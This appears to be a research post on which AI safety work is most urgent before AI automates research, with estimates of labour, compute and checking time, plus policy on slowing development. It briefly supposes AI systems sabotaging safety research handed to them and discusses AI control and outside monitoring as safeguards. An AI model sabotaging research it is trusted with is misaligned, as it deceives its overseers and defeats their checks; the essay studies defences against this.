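Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. If 1,000 people worked on safety for the two years before full automation, the AI systems replacing them could supply the same amount of labour in about 20 hours.

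The need for experiments would slow down AI systems that do safety research. If labour and experiment compute mattered equally, as in Cotra's simple model, 900 times the labour would make research 30 times as fast, and two years' work would take about 24 days. Doing two years' work on a paper now would then save less than a month if nobody needed the paper until after automation.

A month could matter a great deal at that stage. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, so 24 days would bring more than six months of software progress at the old pace. Because they attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, that equals about three months of overall progress at the old pace. Companies would be relying on increasingly powerful systems while safety research for the first of them was still under way.

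So the work least likely to become redundant is work that has to be finished before automation begins. Redwood Research's work on AI control is an example, because before a company hands research over to AI systems, it needs a way to stop them from sabotaging it. An early mistake could also carry over into later generations of AI. If each generation helps to make the next one safe, and each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%, and at the speeds in the table, ten generations might not take long.

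Ways of checking AI-made research are also needed early, and they may be a better example of work with compounding returns. Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks, including two that people spend checking the results. If AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, two of them still spent on checking.

| Improvement | Length of project |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 weeks |
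| AI works twice as fast again | 2.4 weeks |
| People check results in half the time | 1.8 weeks |

At that point, halving checking time saves two and a half times as much time as doubling the AI's speed. Skipping the checks would save even more, which would tempt any company in a hurry.

Methods for checking results can also speed up capabilities research, which needs trustworthy results too. This risk is greater for general tools, such as software that helps AI agents run experiments. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety and both groups adopt the tool, capabilities research gains ten times as many hours. A tool that is useful only for safety research is the better investment unless a general tool does far more for safety.

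### Influence over the pace

Slowing AI development would give all of this work more time. With about 1,100 people in the field, a six-month delay adds 550 researcher-years. With two years left, matching that through recruitment would require 275 more researchers who were fully productive from their first day. A delay would also help with work that more labour can't speed up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. Parliaments and company boards need time to learn to trust a new procedure, however many AI researchers there are.

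Tadepalli's analysis suggests that governments could slow development by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, if experiment compute explains much of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, halving experiment compute reduces software progress by 27% if labour stays the same. Once AI supplies all the labour, halving the computing power for both experiments and AI researchers would halve progress. The limit would need an exemption for safety experiments, or safety research would slow too.

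Regulators would then have to tell the two kinds of research apart, which is one reason to develop measures of compute allocation now. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor those measures. That could give governments a basis for acting, but METR's experience suggests that access isn't enough if the company can decide what the public sees.

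Work on the pace of AI is also the hardest of these options to evaluate. A campaign may change nothing for years, and one company that slows down alone may mostly give its competitors time to catch up. Someone trusted by a government or an AI company could still achieve more here than by writing another paper. A researcher without such connections would probably do better to work on control or checking, where a useful result doesn't depend on rival companies agreeing to wait.
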